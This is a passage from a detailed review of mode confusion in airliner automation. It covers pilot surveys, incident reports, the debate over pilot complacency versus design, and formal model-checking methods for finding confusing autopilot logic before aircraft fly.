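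The aircraft in these studies were mostly older types. Newer aircraft still have the row of mode labels and much of the logic behind it, so they probably have the same problems, but direct evidence is scarce. The newest of the five eye-tracking studies of automation in Sarter's review is from 2015, and none of the others repeated the test with false labels. The finding that pilots can look directly at a wrong mode label and fail to react therefore rests largely on one experiment with 20 people.

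## How common is mode confusion, and is it a failure of pilots or of design?

Airline pilots recall being confused or surprised by their automation about two or three times a year, according to surveys in the Netherlands and Brazil. Most of these events do no harm. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think pilots trust the automation too much and stop watching it closely, while others think the automation and its displays often make it reasonable for pilots to misinterpret what the system is doing.

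### Two or three times a year

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots recruited through the national pilots' association, pilots' websites and preflight briefings. The pilots had between 750 and 27,500 flight hours. Asked to recall their most recent automation surprise, the kind that makes a pilot ask "What is it doing now?", 180 of them described one.

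Pilots in the survey averaged about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every hundred flights, based on the median of 28 flights a month. In 90% of cases, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as being off its course or altitude. One event damaged the aircraft, but many were trivial. One pilot wrote that if a crew programs a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back toward the start of the approach. The pilot added that the reason is clear, but the turn is still surprising for a fraction of a second.

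*Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), an earlier analysis of the same survey, estimated that each pilot has an event serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade put similar questions to 145 pilots in June 2021, 81% of whom flew the Boeing 737 (*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, 2022). The pilots reported an average of 2.01 episodes of mode confusion in their last year of flying, and a third reported none. That year probably fell during the pandemic, when many pilots flew less than usual. When asked about the consequences, 81 pilots said the confusion had not affected the flight, 40 had to correct the aircraft's vertical path, 12 had an unstable approach or a go-around, and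 one chose "accident" but gave no details.

The Brazilian pilots had the most trouble with vertical navigation. Three VNAV modes made up 61% of their answers about which modes had confused or surprised them. Albano and colleagues think one reason is a mode change that can happen during a programmed descent:

1. The flight management computer plots a descent path using the forecast wind, and a mode labeled VNAV PTH keeps the aircraft on it.
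2. If the tailwind is stronger than forecast, the aircraft covers the distance faster, so it has to descend faster to stay on the path. It picks up speed.
3. When it reaches a speed limit, the system lets it drift up to 150 feet above the path.
4. If that is not enough, the mode changes to VNAV SPD, which controls the speed and abandons the path.

The small screen on the computer's keypad unit displays a message calling for more drag, but by then the crew has little time to get back to the path. The aircraft may then miss an altitude restriction, the event that pilots found hardest to explain in the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues.

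Experienced pilots in Brazil also reported fewer episodes. Among those with more than 12,000 flight hours, 53% reported none in the past year, compared with 12% of those with less than 4,000. Pilots may learn to expect an aircraft's odd behavior without learning the reasons for it, which would reconcile this result with the finding of Mauro and colleagues that experience did not help pilots explain surprises. Senior pilots may also fly longer routes, with fewer of the descents and approaches in which confusion is most likely.

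### Incident and accident reports

Surveys depend on what pilots remember months later. Incident reports are usually written sooner after the event and in more detail, but pilots choose which events to report. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of voluntary reports, for automation problems that airline crews described in 2012. They found 234 surprises, 55% of them during arrival or approach.

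The surprise itself was an unexpected mode change in only ten cases. In 149, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. This fits Woods and Sarter's view that crews usually learn of a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than its displays.

Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of these, it was something a pilot did, such as programming the flight management system incorrectly. But in 73 of the 140, the pilot was trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in about 28, the pilot was dealing with an equipment problem. In the remaining cases, about 39 or 18% of the 213, a pilot triggered the surprise without either of these circumstances.

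Regulators have reviewed the problem twice. After the 1994 crash at Nagoya, the FAA formed a team with NASA, European regulators and university advisers to study airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team used accident and incident reports, published research, and meetings with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. In the FAA report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team said it had heard concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft it studied. It traced them to several weaknesses, including poor communication between organizations, gaps in the knowledge of designers as well as pilots, and design and certification processes that paid too little attention to human performance.

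The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together US regulators, industry and researchers, updated that study with much more data. It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and summary data from 9,155 ordinary flights that trained observers had watched from the cockpit. It also interviewed airlines, manufacturers and a training organization.

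The group found that mode confusion was still occurring, although manufacturers had improved some displays and airlines had put more emphasis on mode awareness. Investigators had cited errors in selecting modes in 27% of the 26 accidents. The way crews used modes also contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings that observers gave for use of automation during climb or descent.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cited a 2011 Boeing survey in which 61% of pilots said they repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft type. Only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately.

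### Why these numbers do not give an accident rate

It is tempting to combine these figures into an estimate of how dangerous mode confusion is. The estimate would need the chance that a given mode error leads to an accident, which is

P(accident | mode error) = P(mode error | accident) × P(accident) / P(mode error)

The 27% is probably higher than the first term on the right, the share of all accidents that involve a mode error, because the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group included only accidents that involved the management of the aircraft's flight path or energy. The group warned that its statistics do not represent frequencies across all accidents or incidents.

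The surveys come closer to the last term, how often mode errors occur, but they didn't measure it directly. The Dutch researchers asked about automation surprises, and the Brazilian researchers asked about mode confusion. Trippe and Mauro counted any unexpected action by the automation, including component failures and disconnections. Pilots also can't report what they don't notice, such as the false mode labels that most pilots missed in the simulator.

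The number of voluntary reports that pilots file also depends on what else is happening at the time. Almost 60% of the incident reports in the 2013 review involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. The monthly count of these reports peaked around late 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing a new kind of departure route. Treating the reports as a rate would wrongly suggest that pilots everywhere had suddenly become worse at following a course.

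Harmless surprises also outnumber serious ones so heavily that a survey of a few hundred pilots provides almost no information about the serious ones. In the Dutch survey, one event in 180 damaged an aircraft, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 7,000 to one in 33. Pilots who were asked for their last surprise may also have described their most memorable one instead. Applying the one-in-180 rate to an airline with 2,000 pilots gives about 33 damaging events a year, or 17 if both pilots in each crew count the same event, and neither figure is believable.

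Mode confusion has not made automated airliners more dangerous overall than the aircraft they replaced. In 1996, the FAA team found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been. The group gave automated systems part of the credit, along with better training, procedures and safety data.

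It is hard to say how large that part is. Newer aircraft also have better terrain warnings, for example, which have greatly reduced crashes into high ground. Investigators write detailed reports on accidents that automation helped to cause, but hardly anyone records the ones it prevented. One exception is US Airways Flight 1549, which ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. The NTSB found that the aircraft's automatic stall protection had helped.

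### Two explanations

Some researchers look for the cause of an automation surprise in the individual pilot. De Boer and Dekker cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model as an example. In this model, a pilot whose automation consistently works well comes to trust it too much and checks it less. Because nothing goes wrong, the pilot has no reason to start checking again, and the habit grows into "learned carelessness." The pilot then loses track of the situation and doesn't notice when the automation does something unwanted. Under this model, a surprise is a failure to meet an assumed standard of how attentive a pilot should be. The natural remedy is to make pilots better at monitoring and more resistant to complacency.

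The other group treats the crew and the automation as one system, in which a surprise is a breakdown of coordination. De Boer and Dekker use a 2016 model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which pilots interpret everything they see through their current understanding of the situation and overlook or explain away small discrepancies. When the mismatch grows too large to explain away, the pilots are surprised and have to find a new interpretation.

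On this view, the important question is why the old interpretation made sense. On Turkish 1951, for example, the crew had good reason to expect the throttles to move to idle. In the conference talk *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) described an accident whose crew had no training, written guidance or likely experience that could have protected them. Telling such a crew to monitor better would not have told them what to look for. The remedies are then simpler automation, clearer feedback, and training that prepares pilots for ambiguous situations.

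Supporters of the joint-system view also object to the individual view's vocabulary. De Boer and Dekker write that terms such as "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness" have "no explanatory power" and serve only to blame the operator. If a pilot did not know which mode was active, saying that the cause was a loss of mode awareness adds little.

### What the Dutch pilots' answers can decide

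De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of conflicting predictions from the two models and compared them with the survey.

| Question | Individual model | Joint-system model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust in the automation? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% chose the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered it? | A warning system or the other pilot | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% a warning system, 5% the other pilot |
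| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% system malfunction, 24% wrong manual input, 19% poor system knowledge; 38 pilots named too much trust and 25 poor awareness |

They concluded that all three results favored the joint-system model, but this overstates the support from their statistical tests. The tests on trust and discovery showed that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, but neither model had predicted an even spread.

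A defender of the individual model can also question each result. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote only that one bad experience may reduce trust considerably, and 41% of the pilots did report some loss. A pilot who has been surprised three times a year for a decade has probably already adjusted their trust. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that reported trust is an uncertain guide to how closely people monitor automation, and the survey did not measure monitoring.

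The result on discovery is weaker still, because the question almost guarantees it. A pilot who exclaims "What is it doing now?" has already noticed something. If neither pilot notices an event, neither can report it in the survey. The question also did not cover how long the discovery took, although the individual model is mainly about pilots noticing too late.

In the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, however, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of cases, and in 69% of those in which the aircraft left its course. In the Dutch survey, controllers discovered none of the problems. Incident reports probably exaggerate the controllers' role, because filing one can protect a US pilot from a penalty, and pilots have more reason to file when a controller has seen the mistake. But surveys probably understate it, because people may prefer to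 remember catching a problem themselves. De Boer and Dekker mention this possibility but call it "slightly far-fetched."

The answers about causes should be the most informative, but they are hard to interpret because the percentages have different bases. De Boer and Dekker report that too much trust accounted for 12% and poor awareness for 8% of the 315 causes that the pilots named, while the 63% for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. As shares of events, too much trust comes to 21% and poor awareness to 14%. The 19% for poor system knowledge also seems to be a share of events. If so, pilots named too much trust slightly more often than poor system knowledge, the cause that the joint-system model predicted.

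The conclusion therefore depends on whether the reported malfunctions were real, because real malfunctions would not support either model. De Boer and Dekker count the reports as evidence of poor understanding, because certified aircraft systems rarely break and a pilot may call it a malfunction when the automation does something correct but unexpected. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not check the individual events. Trippe and Mauro found that the automation or another aircraft system had apparently set off 24% of the surprises they studied, although the reports rarely contained enough information to confirm this.

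The Brazilian pilots gave different answers to a similar question. They most often blamed high workload and a lack of situational or mode awareness, with 41 mentions each. Poor knowledge of the modes had 30 mentions and trust in the automation had 15. Albano and colleagues concluded that human factors were the most prominent cause. But blaming a lack of mode awareness is circular, as De Boer and Dekker complain, because it explains confusion about modes by a lack of awareness of them. When the same survey asked for the best remedy, 86% of the answers concerned pilots, which is not surprising because three of the four options did, and the other concerned equipment.

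### Pilots or design?

The 2013 review contains evidence for both views. Investigators had judged that pilots were "out of the control loop" in more than half of the 26 accidents and overconfident in the automation in about a quarter. The observers on ordinary flights also found that crews often skipped cross-checks, which rarely caused trouble. One airline called the attitude a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. This attitude is close to the learned carelessness of the individual model. A supporter of the joint-system view would point out that it is also a sensible way to divide attention when the equipment is nearly always right and there is other work to do.

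Other findings are harder to explain as the failures of individual pilots. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, crews who announced and cross-checked their modes correctly could still become confused. Those who avoided confusion did so by anticipating what the automation would do, using more knowledge and more thorough briefings than the procedures required. The group also found that pilots of all ages and cultures made errors in programming the flight management system, and wrote that better training had not eliminated these errors.

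The errors also cluster in vertical navigation. Pilots keep naming it, and Albano and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis of US incident reports that found the same thing. If carelessness were the main cause, the errors would probably be spread across modes roughly in proportion to their use. No survey has measured how much time pilots spend in each mode, so heavy use might explain part of the pattern. But pilots also use lateral navigation heavily, and it made up only a few percent of the Brazilian answers.

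A design can make errors more likely even if the crew should have caught them, which is roughly what the NTSB decided about Asiana 214. The 1996 FAA team had already rejected the choice between blaming pilots and blaming design, describing its findings as "aviation system problems, not just isolated human or machine errors." It warned that fixing one cause in isolation might make flying less safe.

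## Can mode confusion be found in a design before it flies?

Researchers can find some kinds of mode confusion before a design flies. They write down what the autopilot does in each mode and what a pilot would reasonably expect it to do, then have a computer search for a sequence of events after which the two differ. The method has reproduced real altitude errors in under a second. But it can't predict whether a busy pilot will read a label, and its best-known successes in aviation were in finding problems that crews had already run into.

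### Two state machines

The method treats an autopilot as a state machine, which is a set of states plus rules for moving between them. Caps Lock is a small example with two states, and its only rule is that pressing the key switches between them. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) argue in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* that a person's mental model of a device can also be described as a state machine, usually a simple one. An analyst can then give the autopilot and the mental model the same inputs and check whether they still agree.

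A good mental model leaves out some of the system's states. Most drivers, for example, manage well without knowing when an automatic gearbox changes gear. The analyst wants to know whether a missing state ever changes the result of something the operator does.

An often-cited example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned a landing, leveled off at 2,100 feet and been cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain dialed in 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute in vertical speed mode. At 4,000 feet he switched to IAS, a mode in which the aircraft climbs at whatever rate keeps the selected airspeed. Three seconds after the switch, the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a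 minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had in fact armed. While it is armed, the pilot can change the climb mode and the aircraft will still stop at the selected altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to its level-off mode, here labeled ALT CAP, and simultaneously disarms the capture. If the pilot then selects a climb mode, ALT CAP ends and nothing remains armed to stop the climb.

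The table simplifies the two state machines that Rushby and colleagues drew. Each cell gives the result of an event. The table omits the altitude hold button, which ends the climb in both machines.

| State | Pilot selects or adjusts a climb mode | Pilot presses the capture button | Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Aircraft reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: climbing, capture off | No change | Capture armed | No change | Keeps climbing |
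| Aircraft: climbing, capture armed | No change | Capture off | ALT CAP | Altitude hold |
| Aircraft: ALT CAP | Capture off | Not modeled | No change | Altitude hold |
| Crew's model: no limit to the climb | No change | Limit set | No change | Keeps climbing |
| Crew's model: limit set | No change | No limit | No change | Altitude hold |

The crew's model has no row for ALT CAP. On most flights this does no harm, because ALT CAP leads to altitude hold, as the crew expects. The captain's inputs exposed the difference:

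| Event | Aircraft | Crew's model | Will it stop at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain dials in 5,000 feet and starts the climb | Climbing, capture armed | Limit set | Both: yes |
| Captain selects IAS at 4,000 feet | Climbing, capture armed | Limit set | Both: yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | ALT CAP | Limit set | Both: yes |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Climbing, capture off | Limit set | Aircraft: no. Crew: yes |
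| Aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Climbing, capture off | Altitude hold | The crew sees that it did not |

The two machines diverge at the fourth event, but the surprise does not come until the fifth. Between those events, the crew's only clue from the annunciator was a blank space where the armed label ALT had been. It was a weak clue because the same blank appears during every normal level-off.

No display could have stopped the captain from turning the wheel, because nobody can read a label and react in a tenth of a second, and he was presumably already reaching for the wheel. A clear warning could still have helped afterward, since he had roughly 15 to 25 seconds before the aircraft passed 5,000 feet.

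### Searching every state

A person can check five rows by hand, but a real autopilot has far too many. A model checker is a program that starts from a system's initial state and tries every possible event, then does the same from each new state it reaches. It stops when it finds an error or runs out of new states. Test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events.

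Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied a model checker called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") to the MD-88 example. Engineers mostly use Murφ to check computer hardware and communication protocols. Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the crew expected a capture. He then specified a condition that should hold in every state:

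crew expects a capture = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is ALT CAP)

Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer. It printed the sequence that led to the violation: arm the capture, approach the altitude, select vertical speed.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the simulator case, had already found the flaw by examining a specification by hand. They had also proposed a repair. Rushby tested a version of it, then made two further changes:

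1. Keep the capture armed until the aircraft is holding its new altitude, as Leveson and Palmer suggested. Selecting vertical speed during ALT CAP then no longer removes the limit. But Murφ found that pressing altitude hold during the climb now disarmed a capture that the crew still expected.
2. Let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it. Murφ then found that if the crew pressed the capture button during ALT CAP, they would expect the capture to be off, but the aircraft would carry on leveling off.
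3. Ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. Murφ explored all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but did not report the altitude hold problem. This is a good argument for automating the search, because people who have just fixed one fault can easily miss the next. Boeing did so when its 777 software update after Asiana 214 introduced a new fault.

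The third change is less complete than Murφ's result suggests. In Rushby's description, pressing the capture button during ALT CAP changes neither the autopilot nor the crew's expectation. This assumes the crew knows the button does nothing for those few seconds, so they must know about ALT CAP, the mode their model was supposed to leave out. A captain who pressed the button to continue the climb would still be surprised.

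The description also contains no altitudes or climb rates. Leveson and Palmer thought a repaired autopilot might switch rapidly between pitch modes, and a model without those quantities can't rule that out. Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his description matched the real MD-88.

He also used the method to test a display. He modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at random, and Murφ found numerous errors. He then added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the repaired logic, the pilot's beliefs were correct after every action the pilot took.

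So the light removes the divergence for a pilot who always looks at it and believes it. The 747-400 experiment with false mode labels suggests that pilots may not do this reliably.

### An autopilot that no pilot could predict

In the MD-88 example, the analyst has to guess what pilots believe, but a different autopilot, on one of the most widely used airliners, has a flaw that an analyst can identify without that guess.

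Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet in vertical speed mode. At 25,000 feet it switches to its capture mode, and at 26,000 the pilot dials in a new altitude. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, describes what happens next:

| New altitude | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 26,500 feet | Keeps climbing and levels off there |
| 25,500 feet | Descends and levels off there |
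| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot compares the new altitude with the height at which capture mode began, here 25,000 feet. If the new altitude is higher, the aircraft goes to it. If it is lower, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and continues the climb with nothing to stop it.

The height at which capture begins also varies from one climb to the next. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, give a condition that, for a climb, amounts to

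height remaining = v² / (2a)

Here v is the climb rate and a is the vertical acceleration used to level off. An aircraft climbing twice as fast therefore enters capture mode four times as far below its target.

The cockpit displays neither show this altitude in advance nor store it. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, point out that a pilot would have to notice the automatic mode change as it happened and read the altitude at that moment. They also found that the manual did not mention the condition and that pilots did not know about it.

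In 1989, a crew climbing to 27,000 feet had just passed 26,500 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialed in 24,000 while the aircraft was in capture mode. It kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, slowly enough that neither pilot noticed. They were at 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

Rushby tested two mental models against this autopilot. In the first, which pilots might pick up from ordinary flights, capture mode always takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. That model fails at 24,500 feet. The second, implied by the training manual, is that the aircraft never returns to an altitude it has already passed, and it fails at 25,500 feet. No compromise between the two models can work, because the correct rule depends on a height that the pilot cannot see.

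Rushby considered the design flawed. He suggested adding a light beside the altitude window to show whether the aircraft will level off. Alternatively, the autopilot could be redesigned so that changing the altitude during capture puts it into level-change mode, which always goes to the selected altitude. The 1989 crew had proposed a software rule to keep the aircraft from climbing above its last assigned altitude. Rushby thought this would prevent the error but still leave pilots without a simple, accurate model of the autopilot.

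### What a display can leave out

Degani and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into a general test. It asks whether a display and a user's mental model are adequate for a particular task. Either can fail without the other:

| | Display is adequate | Display is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model is adequate | The user can do the task reliably | The user knows the rule but can't see which case applies |
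| Mental model is inadequate | The user sees the information but doesn't know what it implies | The user has neither |

The autopilot with the hidden height belongs in the bottom right cell. Teaching pilots the rule would move it to the top right, because they would know that the height matters but still not know its value. Degani and Heymann conclude that training alone could not solve the problem.

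To apply the test, an analyst first states the task precisely. In the autopilot example, the task requires that the pilot can always tell whether the aircraft will eventually level off at the selected altitude. The analyst then runs the machine and the user's model together, describing each event as the user sees it. Different machine events may look the same to the user, and some may be invisible.

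The combined model can fail in two ways. The machine may do something that has no counterpart in the user's model, which means the model is wrong. Or what the user sees as one event may lead to two results that differ in a way that matters for the task, which means the model is too coarse and the user needs more information. The autopilot failed in this second way when the pilot turned the altitude dial during capture. The test also revealed another ambiguity when the pilot moves the vertical speed wheel while the aircraft is holding altitude with vertical speed armed.

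The test also shows what a display can safely leave out. If two machine states never differ in a way that affects the task, the display can present them as one.

Degani and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has four states and three buttons, here called A, B and C. The user may press any button but must never put the machine into state 4. Button C is always safe. In state 1, B is safe and A is not. In states 2 and 3, A is safe and B is not. So the display must show whether the machine is in state 1, but it need not distinguish state 2 from state 3.

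To find these groups in a larger system, the analyst starts with the broadest groups the task allows, such as "safe" and "dangerous", and splits a group only if the same input could have different consequences for the task in different states of that group. The result is the smallest set of distinctions the user needs. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe algorithms that do this automatically.

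On the original MD-88, the display can't merge "capture armed" with ALT CAP because turning the vertical speed wheel cancels the capture in only one of them, even though the aircraft is on its way to 5,000 feet in both. Leveson and Palmer's repair removes this difference. Pressing the capture button would still have different effects in the two states, so the third change in Rushby's series relies on knowledge that the crew's original model didn't contain.

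Whether an analysis finds mode confusion in a design depends heavily on which tasks the analyst considers. On Turkish 1951, the autothrottle took its height from the left radio altimeter. A crew never needs to know this while both altimeters work, so an analyst who considered only normal flights could reasonably have left it off the display. Leaving information off is safe only if the analyst has listed every task, including the ones that arise when equipment fails, and that list would be much harder to write for an AI agent than for an autopilot.

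### Six features to look for

Comparing two complete models takes work. Designers can also check a specification for features that tend to cause trouble. Leveson and colleagues published a list of six in 1997, which Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, later used in a case study. Airliners have had all six:

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
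|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | Different conditions look alike, or one input has several meanings | "-33" and "-3.3" in the A320's descent window |
| Inconsistent behavior | Similar actions have different results | A firm push on the A300's control wheel disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in land or go-around mode |
| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without a direct command | The MD-88's switch to ALT CAP |
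| Operator authority limit | The system blocks an action by the operator | The A300's autopilot disabled the trim switch on the control wheel |
| Unintended side effect | An input does something beyond what the operator wanted | Pulling back the 777's thrust levers put the autothrottle into HOLD |
| Lack of feedback | The operator can't easily see what the system has done | The A300's stabilizer position was outside the pilots' forward view |

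Rodriguez and colleagues applied the list to the descent logic of an invented flight management system, loosely based on the MD-11's. In one case, the aircraft exceeded a speed limit during descent, and the system leveled it off until it slowed. A message about the speed appeared on the keypad unit, but the mode annunciator did not change, so the pilot had no indication of the mode change.

They also found two messages that looked like a matching pair. "ADD DRAG" meant the pilot had to extend the speed brakes, while "REDUCE DRAG" required no action, because the system would add thrust by itself if the speed kept falling. A pilot who had learned one message could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

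The list is more useful for finding possible problems than for confirming them. For example, every automatic level-off is an indirect mode change, but most surprise nobody. Leveson's group found early on that to identify mode confusion errors they needed a simple model of how the operator understood the software, as well as a specification of the software itself. Rodriguez and colleagues left it to human factors experts to decide which of the features they found were real problems.

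Software called a model checker can do part of the checking. Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison used one to check an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. Three messages on the top line of the pump's screen indicated that medicine was flowing. The check showed that pressing a function key could replace the message while the pump was still running. A nurse who glanced at the screen at that moment might think the pump had stopped.

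### A precise definition

Most of this work used the term "mode confusion" without defining it exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) tried to define it in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*. They compare the machine's behavior as the user perceives it with the behavior the user expects, and consider only the parts that affect safety.

They describe each behavior in two ways. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure, in their technical sense, is a trace together with a set of events that the system may then block. There is no mode confusion if

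traces(perceived) ⊆ traces(expected) and failures(perceived) ⊆ failures(expected)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The machine must therefore not do anything the user has ruled out or block anything the user is counting on. For example, someone who dials a number expects to hear either a ringing tone or a busy signal. Either is acceptable, but silence or the caller's own phone starting to ring is not.

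Bredereke and Lankenau's condition allows a user's expectations to be vague, as long as they are not wrong, whereas other researchers required the two models to match. This fits the idea of mode confusion as a false belief. It also means that a pilot who knows he has no idea what the autopilot will do next is not confused, although he has no mode awareness either. A design could therefore pass this test and still be very hard to fly.

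Their definition gives four causes of mode confusion. The user may have incorrect knowledge of the machine, leave out something important when simplifying that knowledge, miss an event, or lose track of a correct model. Retraining may help with the first cause but will do little if the user cannot see a signal.

Bredereke and Lankenau applied the definition to an automated wheelchair that steers around obstacles. The wheelchair enters its avoidance mode by itself, so a user may not notice and may keep the joystick where it was. After the detour, the same joystick position would send the wheelchair in the wrong direction. The designers had dealt with this by making the wheelchair return to its original heading, but the formal analysis revealed several other problems. The analysis took substantial work for one wheelchair. In slides titled *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke describes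 interviewing a user to obtain the mental model, working out the requirements from the wheelchair's program code, and writing 1,200 lines of specification.

### How much a clean result proves

Each additional yes-or-no setting can double the number of states, so 25 settings give about 34 million combinations and 40 give more than a trillion. Rushby wrote in 2002 that model checkers routinely examined tens of millions of states one by one, and often vastly more with methods that handle many states at once. Quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, are harder to handle. According to Bolton and colleagues, the techniques available in 2013 could handle no more than about six of them.

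Analysts therefore simplify their models. For the autopilot with the hidden height, Rushby reduced altitude to 11 levels, which left only a few hundred states to search. If a simplified model permits sequences that could never happen in flight, the checker may raise false alarms, but it will not miss an error of the kind it is checking for. It can miss one if the model leaves out something the aircraft does.

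Mental models are a more serious difficulty, because an analyst cannot read them directly and, as Donald Norman observed, they are incomplete and unstable. Rushby argues that a plausible model from a training manual is enough, since the analyst is looking for bad designs rather than studying a particular pilot. This works well when a design would surprise a pilot with any plausible model, as the hidden height would. It is less reliable for ruling out surprises, because a design that agrees with the manual may still surprise pilots who have forgotten it.

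Predicting what people will forget can improve the guess. Denis Javaux, a researcher who worked with Rushby, started with a mental model that included complete knowledge of an autopilot and let the rarely used parts fade. The faded model led to mode confusion in uncommon conditions, where the pilots in Sarter and Woods' 1993 simulator study also had trouble.

Even an accurate mental model is little help in predicting what operators will notice. In the case of Asiana 214, a model checker would almost certainly have found that the pilot flying's rule about the autothrottle fails in HOLD mode, but it could not have predicted that all three pilots would miss the HOLD label.

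The method has also found fewer previously unknown problems than the number of papers suggests. The MD-88 error had appeared in a simulator before anyone modeled it, and the hidden height had surprised a crew in 1989. Bolton and colleagues describe a later analysis of the A320's speed protection that reproduced a known problem. Rushby's additional discoveries were in proposed repairs that had not been implemented. These cases show that the method can find real errors, but not how many it would find in a new aircraft or how many false alarms designers would have to sort through.

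A study of car automation comes closer to testing a design in advance. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined an international standard for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. They found 23 transitions for which the standard did not determine what the system should do, so two cars could comply with it and still behave differently. Another 52 transitions broke at least one of their rules for telling the driver what the system was doing. They accepted that some ambiguity is useful because drivers do not need to know everything. The count also does not show how many of the 52 would confuse a driver.

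Industry has been slow to adopt these methods. NASA's Langley Research Center led an initiative on them in the 1990s. Its researchers first analyzed a flight guidance system with a theorem prover, a program that helps an expert build a mathematical proof. They then asked in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* whether model checking would work better. According to Bolton and colleagues, theorem provers can in principle handle larger systems than model checkers, but they need highly trained users and are less likely to reveal unanticipated problems. Bolton and colleagues reported in 2013 that formal modeling was still not standard practice in interface design, although researchers had built tools to make it easier, including one that lets designers fill in tables without knowing formal methods or programming.

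Leveson has also worked on System Theoretic Process Analysis, a broader approach that covers people, software and organizations together. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to systems that humans and automation control jointly. Analysts reason through the ways a control action could be unsafe. They can consider training and company culture, which a state machine leaves out, but their search is not exhaustive.

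## Which displays, procedures and training help, and why have cockpits changed so little?

Pilots notice some automation problems sooner when a display draws the path the aircraft is about to fly. In one early trial, they noticed the problem 40 to 60 seconds sooner in two situations, but the gain was smaller or uncertain in five others. Callouts, rules about switching to simpler automation, and training have less experimental support. Many newer airliners have vertical displays but still show modes as a row of text labels, seemingly for largely economic reasons.

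### Making a mode change easier to notice

Pilots miss many mode changes even though a box appears around each new label, partly because the box is small and they have to be looking near it to notice it. In a 2001 simulator study, Nikolic and Sarter compared standard feedback with two displays designed for peripheral vision. Pilots using the peripheral displays detected more of the changes that the automation made by itself, and responded faster. The peripheral displays interfered with other visual tasks no more than the standard feedback did.

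A sound can also reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere. The FAA suggests one for some situations in which the autopilot is close to its limits, a principle that Rosenkrans says some specialists call "bark before bite." For example, ice on one wing can make an aircraft roll. The autopilot may correct for this without alerting the pilot until it reaches its limit and disconnects, and the aircraft suddenly rolls. An earlier warning lets the pilot take over before that happens. But a sound for every mode change would probably become a nuisance, since modes can change every minute or two.

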